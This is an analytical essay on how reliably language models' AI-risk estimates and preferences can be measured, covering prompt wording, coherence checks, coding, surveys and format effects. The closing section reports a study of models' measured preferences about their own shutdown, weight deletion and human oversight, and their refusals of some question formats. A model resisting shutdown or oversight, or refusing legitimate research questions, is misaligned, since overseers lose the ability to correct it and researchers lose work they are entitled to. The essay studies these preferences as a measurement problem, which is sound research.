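Kauk measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation. This is the share of the variation in the answers that comes from lasting differences between models and settings, as opposed to chance differences between runs. It was 0.54 for a single run. The reliability of an average of n runs follows from the reliability r of one run:

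n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 5 × 0.54 / (1 + 4 × 0.54) = 0.85

The value of 0.54 is low both because answers vary between runs and because the models' average answers are so similar. The published figures imply that a single run typically differed from the model's own average by about 4 percentage points. The models differed from each other by only slightly more, so one run per model would be a poor basis for saying which models give higher risk estimates.

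Despite the 88% figure, all runs named the same cause in only 72% of the combinations of model and setting.

The study didn't test whether the answers would change with a different question format. Kauk acknowledges that he used one English prompt and suggests varying the wording, language and context. He ran a pilot with an earlier version of the prompt but didn't analyse the results.

Informal polls by the AI company Opper hint that the estimated probability can vary. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose 10% for human extinction. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 chose the 26% to 50% range. Opper also told 49 models to calculate their own estimates without using anyone else's. The median was 21%, but this was for a broader outcome that included catastrophes short of extinction. The polls differ in wording, answer options and models,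 so they can't show which of these affected the estimates.

The same problem arises with people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted a question from the survey of AI researchers for an audience at Harvard and found a median answer of about 50% before the event. The study lists several likely causes for the gap from the researchers' answers: the audience had chosen to come, it wasn't made up of AI researchers, the question added a remark about "unimpeded" AI development, the answers were collected in bins, and more than two years had passed since the survey.

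### Does the prompt favour loss of control?

The outcome in Kauk's question includes the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and the prompt defines rogue AI by the difficulty of controlling agents far more intelligent than humans. If humanity loses its power to AI, it has more or less lost control over AI by definition. A model could therefore pick rogue AI as the cause by matching its description to that of the outcome, without comparing the ways a catastrophe might happen.

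The overlap probably isn't the whole explanation. The description of competitive pressures also mentions ceding control to AIs, dependence on them and the displacement of humanity, yet only 10% of answers chose it. Kauk also shuffled the four causes for every call, so a preference for one position in the list can't explain the result.

The causes can also be links in one chain. For example, competition could push a company to release an unsafe AI, which then escapes its control. The prompt states that the causes can interact and asks for the most important driver, so the model has to choose between the early cause (competition) and the late one (loss of control). There is no option for a combination of causes or for a fifth cause.

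The question asks for the primary cause if the extreme outcome occurred, so the near absence of malicious use from the answers doesn't show that models consider misuse unlikely or harmless. For example, a model might give misuse a 20% chance of causing some large disaster and loss of control a 5% chance. If one in 200 misuse disasters and half of the loss-of-control disasters end in extinction, the chance of extinction is 0.1% from misuse and 2.5% from loss of control. The model should then name loss of control as the likelier cause of extinction, even though it considers a misuse disaster four times as likely as a loss-of-control disaster.

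Naming loss of control in 88% of the answers also doesn't mean that it has an 88% probability. A model that gives the four causes probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and always names the most likely one, would name the first cause in every run. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply the 10% estimate by 88% to get a probability of extinction through loss of control.

A researcher could test the effect of the overlap by asking about extinction alone, with disempowerment as a separate outcome. They could test the effect of the list by adding "another cause" as an option, or by asking for the cause before showing any options. If loss of control kept its lead in all these versions, that lead would be better evidence about the models and less likely to be an effect of the prompt.

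### An echo of published opinion

Kauk thinks the models' answers probably echo what people have written about AI risk and are shaped by the training that makes models safe and helpful. Eighteen percent of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or similar sources. The survey question and its published results may also have been in the training data.

If the models are repeating human estimates, that would explain why they agree so much more than people do. If every model had absorbed roughly the average of the same estimates, their answers would cluster around that average even though the estimates were far apart. In that case, the agreement wouldn't make the figure more credible.

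The survey's median for this question was 5%, so the models aren't simply repeating its result. Other well-known figures are closer to 10%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% and his remark that anyone who gives such numbers is "just making a wild guess". A model trained on many such articles might learn the estimate but not Hinton's caveat.

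The explanations are weak evidence about where the number came from. The prompt's template puts the explanation last, so a model that doesn't reason beforehand writes its probability before justifying it. If the explanation cites expert surveys, they may be the source of the figure or just a respectable justification for it. A model can also draw on surveys without mentioning them.

Kauk also leaves open the possibility that some models draw on knowledge of their own abilities. The higher estimates from expensive models would be consistent with this, but also with differences in training data. He suggests checking whether the estimates follow measured capabilities and whether they persist in models trained without published estimates.

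In cybersecurity, agreement between language models and people depended on what they were estimating. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) compared estimates from human experts and experts simulated by language models of how AI would change parts of a cyberattack. The two groups gave similar probabilities that the steps of an attack would succeed, but the models often predicted much smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. Probabilities have to lie between 0 and 1, which leaves less room for disagreement. Total risk is the product of all these factors, so the two groups could rank attacks differently by total risk even where their probabilities match.

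### Probabilities that have to fit together

A coherence check tests whether a set of probabilities obeys the rules of probability theory. Suppose a model answers the following invented questions, each in its own conversation:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% |
| The same, with loss of control as the primary cause | 7% |
| The same, with competitive pressures as the primary cause | 5% |
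| The same, with malicious use as the primary cause | 4% |
| The same, with organisational failures as the primary cause | 3% |
| The same, with loss of control to a deceptive AI as the primary cause | 8% |
| AI does not cause human extinction or similar disempowerment | 93% |

A special case can't be more probable than the category that contains it. Each cause is below the total of 10%, but loss of control to a deceptive AI gets 8% while loss of control in general gets 7%. The ordering is therefore wrong too, because a list sorted by likelihood would put the special case above the wider category.

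Only one cause can be the primary one, so the probabilities of the four main causes should sum to no more than the 10% total, or less if other causes are possible. They sum to 19%. The check doesn't show whether the total is too low or the probabilities of the causes are too high. Scaling the four down to sum to 10% gives about 3.7%, 2.6%, 2.1% and 1.6%, in the same order as before, so a model can fail this check and still give a usable ordering.

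The sum would also help detect whether a model is echoing a learned figure. If a model has learned to attach 10% to any question about an AI catastrophe, it will give each of the four causes about 10%, for a total of about 40%. Kauk asked for only one probability per run, so his data can't show this pattern.

People's answers to the original survey contain a similar inconsistency. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gave each participant one of three wordings. One asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI, which is a special case of what the general wording asked about, extinction or disempowerment caused by AI. Yet the median answer was 10% for the special case and 5% for the general wording. The means were 19.4% and 16.2%, a gap of almost three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation if the wordings were assigned at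 random. Different people answered each version, so no one contradicted themselves, but naming a cause seems to have raised the estimates. Naming a cause might also raise a model's estimates.

### Coherence checks on forecasting models

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built ten such checks and applied them to questions about future events, mostly unrelated to AI risk. They treated the probabilities as prices and calculated the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them. If a model gives an event the probability p and its opposite q, the violation is

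V = −2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

V is 0 when p and q add up to 100%. The team counted a check as failed if V was at least 0.01, roughly the value for probabilities of 50% and 60%. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%, where most estimates of the chance of human extinction lie. Probabilities of 10% and 97% add up to only 107%, but they fail because V is about 0.022. The 10% and 93% in the invented example give a V of 0.003 and pass.

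The table shows how often o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model, failed some of the checks on questions from prediction markets and news articles.

| Check | Rule | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one question get the same probability | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | An event is no more likely than anything it implies | 27% | 18% |
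| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |

The rule for consequences only sets an upper limit, so even two unrelated answers will often satisfy it, while the other rules require values to match within a small tolerance. The lower failure rate for consequences therefore doesn't necessarily mean that o1-mini was better at applying that rule.

More recent models do well on some checks and badly on others. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone on the English items, while Mistral Large made this error in 10% of cases. But when a stronger condition should have shifted the probability one way, all five models tested got the direction wrong in 28% to 33% of cases. The first error is a textbook example in psychology, so the models may have learned to recognise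 it.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 with access to news searches in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. Its squared error was 0.047 for opposites and 0.224 for three or more outcomes when exactly one must occur. If these are average squared gaps, the probabilities typically missed a total of 100% by about 22 and 47 percentage points, respectively. Anyone ranking mutually exclusive causes by such probabilities would need to check the order using another question format.

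Averaging ten runs reduced violations of the probability rules for opposites and mutually exclusive outcomes by 42%. If the errors were purely random, averaging should have reduced them by at least 68%, so much of the incoherence must persist from run to run. A study with five runs per setting, like Kauk's, could therefore report a precise average that still conflicts with the model's other answers.

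The method of reading out a probability also affects the result. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared two methods on the same model, Qwen3.8-27B. The violation for opposites was 0.293 when the probability came from the first token of the answer and 0.122 when the model wrote the number out. Jev, a model designed to return probabilities for decisions of a fixed type, had a smaller violation of 0.064. It still gave three exclusive options a total that was 0.14 too high, and its probabilities for yes/no questions differed from those for choices among options.

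A model can give coherent answers more easily when all the questions are in one conversation, because it can adjust each answer to fit the earlier ones. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) therefore treats coherence within one chat as a weaker requirement than coherence across separate chats. When the probabilities for a set of causes add up correctly in one reply, this may show only that the model can do the arithmetic.

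Coherent forecasts can also be inaccurate. Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent models tended to be better forecasters, with a correlation of 0.92 for the conditional check on market questions. But the correlation for the opposites check was −0.36 on news questions, and a model that answered 50% to everything would pass that check perfectly. When Yuan and colleagues had a language model without special training reconcile GPT-5.1's forecasts, the forecasts became fully consistent but about 4% less accurate. A model they trained to use GPT-5.1's written reasoning made the forecasts 9% more accurate and removed over 80% of each type of violation. Nobody can score forecasts of human extinction for accuracy in this way, so only their coherence can be tested.

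### From open answers to counts

All these checks apply to outcomes the researcher has already named. To learn which risks a model brings up by itself, the researcher has to ask an open question, such as which harms from AI are the most serious, and repeat it many times in fresh conversations. The researcher then writes a codebook that defines each category, assigns every reply to one or more categories, and counts the replies in each.

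Coding requires judgment. "AI systems take over critical infrastructure" could count as loss of control, a cyberattack or both. Two people should therefore code the same replies independently, and the researcher should report how far they agree beyond chance. Cohen's kappa is a common measure:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each find loss of control in 10% of replies and agree on 90% of them. They would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% by chance alone, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44. The raw agreement of 90% sounds much better than a kappa of 0.44 because most replies don't mention the risk.

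The number of replies that mention a risk measures how readily the risk comes up in answer to this question, not how severe the model considers it. The count depends on the question's wording and on how many harms the model lists. If a model lists three harms per reply, disinformation might appear in 95 of 100 replies because it is a standard example, and an engineered pandemic in 20, but the same model could still rate the pandemic as far more severe.

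A model may leave out a risk that it would rate as serious if asked about it directly. If a model is asked for its single greatest concern and names loss of control in all 100 replies, every other risk scores zero, whether the model would rate it almost as serious or negligible. People may leave out a risk because they have never thought of it, but a language model's training data probably covers every common AI risk. When a model omits one, it is more likely because the reply was short, the model interpreted the question in a way that excluded it, or the model tends to give a familiar list.

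A British survey shows how much a supplied list can change people's answers. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 adults in 2024 to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It compared the results with a 2023 YouGov poll that let people choose up to three causes from a list.

| Cause of extinction | Open question | YouGov's list |
|---|---|---|
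| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

For these five causes, the two orderings differ only in the first two places, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.8. The percentages differ more. Almost everyone in the open survey named three causes, while YouGov's respondents chose about two on average, so percentages should tend to be higher in the open survey, but AI's was lower. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI unprompted but find it plausible when they see it listed, or that they worry about looking silly for bringing it up. The surveys took place a year apart and their categories don't match exactly, so the format may not account for the whole difference.

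Which risk comes first also depends on how the answers are coded. Climate change leads the open answers if nuclear weapons and war are separate categories. When Rethink Priorities put all war and weapons of mass destruction in one category, it rose to 75%, ahead of climate and environment together at 65%. GPT-4o-mini assigned the codes and people checked them, but checking can't determine how broad a category should be.

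### Two surveys of experts

Two recent expert surveys seem to disagree about AI risk. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, and report that only 3% prioritised existential risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to assess 24 AI risks. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments took no additional measures.

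| | Survey of AI researchers | Survey of AI risk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | More than 4,000 AI researchers | 272 people with experience or publications in AI risk and related fields |
| Items | Whatever participants wrote | 24 risks with definitions |
| Answer | One main worry in free text | 100 points spread over five levels of severity |
| Dimension | Worry | Severity over five years |
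| Highest-ranking items | Malicious use, misuse, misinformation | Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks |

The surveys differ in both population and format, so comparing them can't show how much either one matters. The second survey was also a Delphi study, in which participants see each other's ratings and reasons between rounds and can revise their own. Its definition of catastrophe includes any harm that causes more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a much lower bar than extinction. A researcher could, without contradiction, expect cyberattacks to cause such losses and still not name extinction as the main worry.

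The 3% figure also depends on the coding. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam says the team coded 3,718 answers by hand and acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories. The existential risk code applied to 3.4% of answers, alignment and control to 4.0%, and disempowerment to 1.0%. The percentages for all codes add up to well over 100%, so some answers had several codes. The three categories together therefore cover between 4.0% and 8.4% of answers, depending on how much they overlap. At 8.4%, a combined category would rank fourth, just behind misinformation at 8.8%, whereas existential risk alone ranks sixteenth.

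A supplied list can also raise risks that few people would bring up themselves. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race among companies or states to build AI quickly, tied for the highest severity in the Delphi study. Karanam's table has no separate code for it, and the closest codes are profit-driven development (3.2%), speed (1.6%) and geopolitics (0.2%). AI researchers may consider this race less important than risk experts do, or they may see it as a cause of other harms and name those harms instead.

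Even within the Delphi study, the order depends on how the answers are summarised. The five most severe risks have average scores between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, and three of them tie at 3.49. Competitive dynamics drops to fourth among these five when they are ranked by the chance of catastrophe, with 16.6% compared with 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. The same average of 3.5 can mean no chance of catastrophe, if experts put half their points on level 3 and half on level 4, or a 25% chance, if they spread the points evenly over levels 2 to 5.

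The experts rated severity only for risks in their own fields, and each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. A gap of a few hundredths of a point could therefore reflect who rated which risk.

The study's best evidence on format comes from a second question, which asked all the experts on the same panel to choose the three risks that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and power centralisation second with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth, but ranked only twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own expertise may stand out more, or that the experts weighed concerns missing from the severity scale. Here too, the questions differ in more than format, because one asks about concern and the other about severity.

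How the list divides up the risks also affected the choices. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's website, defines disinformation and influence at scale separately from the loss of a shared reality through personalised misinformation. These two risks received 22.1% and 21.6% of the experts' choices. A single item covering both would probably have approached or overtaken weapons and cyberattacks, unless nearly everyone who chose one also chose the other. In Karanam's coding, many answers about either would presumably count as misinformation.

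With language models, a researcher can avoid the problem of different populations by asking the same model in every format, each in a separate conversation. A brief search found no study that has done this with one list of AI risks.

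## The same items under different wordings and formats

In the experiments closest to that missing study, researchers gave the same models moral dilemmas, survey questions or possible events in a model's own future, and varied the wording or format. Light rewording often leaves the answers unchanged, but reversing a scale, adding a neutral option or switching formats can change them substantially.

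### Rewording the question

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models which of two problems they would deal with first. In one case, rain was falling on an unframed watercolour and on a healthy spaniel in a waterproof coat. The paper compared 262 questions with rewritten versions and put each rewrite to the models four times. Two other language models first checked that every rewrite kept the original's meaning and constraints. The choices were robust to these rewrites, though the paper warns that other rewording could have an effect. The check on meaning is worth copying, because a paraphrase that changes the question can make a consistent model look inconsistent.

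*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), however, found that asking a Mistral model how it "perceives" a proposition, instead of asking for its "perspective," noticeably changed its measured political position.

An ordering can also change while every answer stays the same. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) used the clinical decisions of twelve models to infer how each one ranks four values. The decisions were consistent under different prompts. Physicians then relabelled which values were at stake in each case, and the researchers refitted the scores to the same decisions. The top value stayed the same for 6 of the 12 models and the complete order for only 2. Random orders would match the original top value for 3 models on average and the complete order for 0.5, so the result is only slightly better than chance. Comparisons of the models with a panel of physicians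 were more robust to the relabelling than the rankings were.

### Reversing the scale or the question

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 four-option questions from international opinion surveys. They varied the direction of the rating scale, so that 1 meant "very important" in one version and "not at all important" in the other. They also varied whether the model had to reply with only the number or with the full text of the answer.

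Both changes altered the answers of all five models. With answers rescaled from 0 to 1, the average shift was often larger than 0.114, which is the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data. As with the cybersecurity ratings, though, these shifts don't necessarily change how the items rank.

The usual remedy is to ask in both directions, recode the reversed answers and average the two. On a seven-point scale, a reversed rating r becomes 8 − r. A model that rates the pandemic 6 on the normal scale and 2 on the reversed one is consistent, and its average is 6. A model that answers 6 both times, ignoring the labels, gets an average of 4. A risk rated this way therefore ends up in the middle of the list and looks moderate. To catch this, researchers have to check the gap between the two ratings for each risk after recoding, as well as the average.

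In a pair question, the researcher can reverse the question itself and ask which risk is less likely. This catches a habit that swapping the options can't. Suppose a model names the pandemic with probability s just because it is the more striking phrase, and otherwise follows a view that favours the pandemic as the likelier risk with probability p. It then names the pandemic with these probabilities:

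- "Which is more likely?": s + (1 − s)p
- "Which is less likely?": s + (1 − s)(1 − p)

With s = 0.4 and p = 0.5, both values are 0.7. The model picks the pandemic in 70% of its answers when asked which risk is more likely, and in 70% when asked which is less likely. After recoding, the average is 50%, which correctly shows that the model has no view. The method fails if the model treats a striking name as evidence that the risk is likely, because its answers to the two questions will then agree.

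Yes-or-no questions also need to be tested under different wordings and formats. Earlier work had found that models' moral verdicts lean towards one of the two answers. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, attributes this to answer order and wording rather than to a change in moral judgment.

### Adding a neutral option

*Utility Engineering* concluded from forced choices that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than lives in others. Khan and colleagues tested whether this result depends on the model having no way to declare a tie. They asked GPT-4o about all 55 pairs of the 11 countries in that analysis, in both directions and three times each, on two scales. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, the model chose the midpoint every time, so every country scored 0.50. On a four-point scale without a midpoint,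 the scores formed a hierarchy.

Khan and colleagues take this as evidence that the question largely constructs the preference. The result does show that GPT-4o declines to rank lives when it can, but not that its forced choices are meaningless. If the model had no leaning at all, asking in both directions should have given every country about 0.50 on the four-point scale too. It could have a weak leaning that only breaks ties, or a stronger one that is masked when it gives the more acceptable answer. Varying the number of people in each country would help to distinguish these, because a model with only a weak leaning should still save ten people in one country rather than nine in another, whichever country has the ten.

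In *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?*, Nikolaev (2026) asked models about issues on which reasonable people disagree and countries have adopted opposite policies, such as nuclear power and the legal status of sex work. Models answered on a five-point scale between two opposing stances, so they could declare indifference but couldn't support both stances. Large and small models alike rarely declared neutrality. Their answers were often incoherent, but when they did take a stance, they agreed closely with each other.

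GPT-4o always chose the neutral option on questions about human lives, but models seldom chose it on questions about public policy, plausibly because ranking lives by nationality is taboo and having a view on nuclear power isn't. Nobody seems to have tested how often models choose it on questions about AI risks. They may well consider it acceptable to call one risk more likely than another, in which case they would mostly choose the neutral option when two risks seem about equally likely.

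The label on the neutral option somewhat affects how often models choose it. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models that had to allocate healthcare overwhelmingly chose a third option, "decide randomly". The rate stayed high when the label was "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance", but fell when it was "decline to choose", though models still chose the option in most trials. Randomising and declining are different answers, and so are "equally likely" and "it depends". *Mind the Gap* offers "Equal Preference" and "Depends" as separate options. In a ranking of risks, "Equal Preference" would mean a tie, while "Depends" would suggest that the question needs more detail.

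### Changing the task around the items

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, compared changes to a story with changes to the instructions. They collected 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and had four models decide whether to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. The models could also give no verdict. Some changes to the story were surface edits, such as adding a remark about the weather, while others retold it from another point of view without the forum's jargon. Two reviewers checked 100 altered stories and found the moral conflict intact in all of them.

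The table shows how often the verdict changed. The last row shows how often three runs on the original story did not all agree, which the paper uses as its measure of noise.

| Change | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 72B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface edit | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| Different point of view | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% | 22.8% |
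| Instructions in a separate system message | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% | 22.5% |
| Free advice instead of a verdict | 47% | 53% | 51% | 69% | 55.0% |
| Three original runs not identical | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 8.3% |

Surface edits probably have a small effect of their own, at least for GPT-4.1, although the paper concludes that they cause no more change than noise does. The paper's two figures aren't directly comparable, because the noise figure counts any disagreement among three runs, while the flip rate compares one new answer with the majority of three. If a story has two plausible verdicts, chance alone produces a flip rate of between one third and two thirds of the noise figure, or about 3% to 6% here. GPT-4.1's flip rate is almost twice the top of that range.

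The paper's main claim, that the instructions matter more than the story, also needs qualifying. Verdicts blaming the other party were by far the most stable, and they made up 55.6% of the full set. They were a smaller share of the sample used to test the instructions, which had equal numbers of four kinds of verdict. Some of the rise from 7.5% to over 20% must therefore come from the choice of sample. The differences between models are harder to explain this way. Moving the same instructions into a system message changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and only 11% of Claude's.

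The switch to free advice is the closest change here to a change of format. The share of verdicts against the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21.0% of the replies assigned no blame that a classifier could identify. Part of the 55% comes from the coding, since two people who sorted such replies into the five categories agreed with a kappa of only 0.57. Kappa rose to 0.76 when they only had to say whether the narrator was to blame. But a fall of three quarters is too large to attribute to coding alone, so a model that has to give a verdict blames people whom it would otherwise comfort and advise.

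Verdicts changed most often in the dilemmas where repeated runs already disagreed, so repeating a question in one format gives some indication of which verdicts are likely to change with the wording or format. Four reasoning models were no less affected by changes to the instructions than the other models.

These are verdicts on single cases, but Khan and colleagues come closer to a ranking with a hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, to make 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. The models then either rated their preference between the two letters or rated each letter separately. The average preference differed significantly between the two methods on three dimensions, by 0.076 to 0.168 on a scale from −1 to 1.

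Asking for a reason before the rating affected some dimensions more than others. It shifted the preference between long-term and short-term styles by 0.770, but the preference on attitudes to hierarchy by only 0.015. A researcher who compares pairwise comparisons made with reasoning to ratings made without it could easily mistake the effect of reasoning for an effect of the format.

### Fifteen outcomes in five formats

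*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) is the most direct test of formats so far. It uses 15 outcomes that might matter to a model if it has interests, such as shutdown, loss of memory between conversations, repetitive work and human oversight. Hung asked eight models about them in five formats, five times each, and collected 11,400 answers for scoring.

| Format | What the model does | Score | Answers |
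|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Chooses between two described states | Thurstonian latent score | 2,400 |
| Self-prediction | Predicts a choice it is about to make | Thurstonian latent score | 1,200 |
| Numerical threshold | Collects points until the cost, described in numbers, is too high | Level where it stops | 3,000 |
| Verbal threshold | The same, with the cost described in words | Level where it stops | 2,400 |
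| Exchange rate | States how much of one outcome is worth another | Logarithm of the rate | 2,400 |

In the threshold formats, the model is told to collect as many points as possible, but also that one option carries a penalty, such as a stated degree of some outcome. The penalty rises from question to question. If a model takes the points at levels 1, 2 and 3 but not at 4 and 5, its threshold is 3.5, halfway between 3 and 4. Real answers can also skip a level. If the model takes the points at levels 1, 2 and 4 only, the Spearman–Kärber method that Hung used still gives 3.5, because with evenly spaced levels the result depends only on how many the model accepts. The method also gives a value if the model accepts every level or none, which a fitted curve can't do.

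A latent score, a threshold and a log rate have different units. To make them comparable, Hung aligned them so that a higher score always means greater willingness to accept the outcome, then rescaled the scores within each combination of model and format to the same average and spread. The rescaled scores show each model's profile, meaning how high or low it places each outcome relative to the other 14.

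### Splitting the variance

Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set out in a 1972 book, treats a measurement as one draw from all the measurements a researcher could have made. Researchers use it to split the variance of the scores into parts and work out which parts would reappear in a new draw. Hung's results for the five models with complete data were as follows.

| Source | Variance | Share | What it means |
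|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.1883 | 17.9% | Models and formats agree on where the outcome belongs |
| Format by outcome | 0.3124 | 29.7% | A format moves the outcome in the same way for all models |
| Model by outcome | 0.0279 | 2.7% | A model differs from the others in every format |
| Model by format by outcome | 0.1963 | 18.6% | A model differs from the others, but only in some formats |
| Residual | 0.3279 | 31.1% | Answers vary between repeats |

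To find out how reliably the study measures what is distinctive about a model, Hung divides the model-by-outcome variance by itself plus the error that remains after averaging. Averaging over five formats divides the three-way variance by 5, and averaging over five repeats in each format divides the residual by 25:

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.35

This generalisability coefficient means that a new set of five formats and five repeats would reproduce about 35% of the variance in the differences between the models' profiles. With one format and one repeat, there is no averaging to reduce the error variance, and the coefficient drops to 0.05.

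The formula also shows that adding formats raises the coefficient more than repeating the questions does. Doubling the repeats from five to ten halves only the residual term and raises the coefficient to 0.38. Doubling the formats instead requires the same number of answers but halves both error terms, which raises the coefficient to 0.52. With five formats, even unlimited repeats would leave it at 0.42. Hung calculates that a coefficient of 0.80 would take about 38 formats, assuming each new format is a fresh draw from the same population, which would not be true of a 38th way of asking a forced choice.

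The paper's headline figure compares the two variances that describe differences between models:

0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 87.6%

So 87.6% of the variation between models' profiles depends on the format. Some of this would appear even if the formats made no difference, because each score is an imprecise estimate. Hung estimated how much by simulating 200 studies in which a single profile for each model produced the answers in all five formats. The format-dependent share averaged 27.8% across the simulations, exceeded 36.5% in only 5% of them and reached 44.2% at most. The measured share stayed between 77.7% and 93.4% when Hung left out any one format, any one model or four problematic outcomes.

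The accuracy of the simulated floor depends on how closely its invented profiles match those of real models. The five models in the analysis had similar profiles, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.95, so there was little difference between them to detect in any format. If the simulated models differed more than the real ones did, the floor is too low. The gap between 36.5% and 87.6% is wide enough that some format effect would probably remain even if the simulated profiles matched the real ones better.

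### One model's ordering, or the differences between models?

Hung presents 0.348 as the coefficient for the ranking that a model gives the outcomes, but it measures only how well the formats agree on what sets one model apart from another. It leaves out the 17.9% of variance on which models and formats agree. A test of whether GPT-5.6 Sol has a stable ordering would include that variance, because a preference that Kimi K3 shares is still GPT-5.6 Sol's. It would also have to count the format-by-outcome variance as error, because that variance comes from changes in format that reorder the outcomes for every model.

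The coefficient for a typical model's own ordering, which the paper doesn't report, follows from the same components:

(0.1883 + 0.0279) / (0.1883 + 0.0279 + (0.3124 + 0.1963)/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.65

For one format and one repeat it is 0.21, and about 11 formats would bring it to 0.80. These figures are much better than 0.35, 0.05 and 38, but 0.21 is still poor, and most studies use only one format and one repeat. The ordering that the models share is also the part most likely to come from training texts they have in common.

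For risks, the ordering that language models share matters (for example, whether they put loss of control above unemployment), and so do the differences between models (for example, whether Claude ranks loss of control higher than Gemini does). Hung's data suggest that the differences are much harder to measure.

Hung also calculated a coefficient for each of the 15 outcomes. Human oversight had the highest, at 0.894, followed by criticism at 0.769 and the properties of a successor model at 0.746. Shutdown had 0.305, and four outcomes, including memory loss and the deletion of a model's weights, had zero. The coefficient for human oversight means that the five models placed it differently and that their differences were much the same in every format. It doesn't mean that the models want oversight. With only five models, all of these estimates are rough, and the highest is probably partly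 due to chance.

### Which formats agree

Averaged over the models, the scores from forced choice and self-prediction correlate at 0.99. This is unsurprising because both formats ask about the same kind of choice, and Hung suggests treating them as one. The two threshold formats, numerical and verbal, correlate at 0.86. But forced choice correlates with the numerical threshold at 0.01 and with the verbal threshold at −0.29.

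With 15 outcomes, such correlations are imprecise. The 95% interval around 0.01 runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, which is compatible with moderate agreement but not with a correlation as high as 0.86.

The negative value might also be a mistake. The published version of the verbal threshold covered only unpleasant outcomes, so Hung had to write the wording for pleasant ones. He acknowledges that an error in its direction could explain both negative correlations he found. An error that reversed the whole format is unlikely, because correcting it would turn the 0.86 between the two threshold formats into −0.86, and the formats would still disagree. An error limited to the pleasant outcomes is still possible but wouldn't affect the 0.01.

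### Refusals depend on the format

A format can also change the ordering by changing which questions get an answer. In Hung's study, 92.3% of answers in the verbal threshold format were usable, compared with 71.9% in the exchange rate format, where 8.6% of answers were refusals. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4% of all questions, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused none. All eight models had already passed a screening test that required them to engage with at least half of 50 questions, so passing a general test of willingness doesn't guarantee that a model will answer in a particular format.

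Refusals can bias the ordering, as can items missing from a ranked list, so a ranking should come with the refusal rate for each item and format.

When asked for exchange rates, Claude answered zero every time, which leaves no differences between outcomes to rank. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered zero 96% of the time but stayed in the analysis. Rescaling stretches its few nonzero answers to the same spread as a full set of real answers, so Gemini's profile in this format may be mostly noise. This can't explain the main result, because the format-dependent share stays above 80% whichever format one leaves out.

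The analysis needs a score in every cell, so Hung dropped Claude, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3, which had gaps. Unlike the other two, Hermes had gaps mostly because a third of its replies reached the length limit. The gaps also make it hard to interpret the comparison between Hermes and Llama, which share a base model and differ only in later training. Their profiles correlate at just 0.05, which could mean that later training determines a model's preferences, or only that Hermes' scores are mostly noise.

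### No ordering, or poor formats?

Hung's study is a single-author preprint from a research sprint, and he used one wording for each format. The reported format effect therefore includes any effect of the wording. Separating the two would require several wordings in every format.

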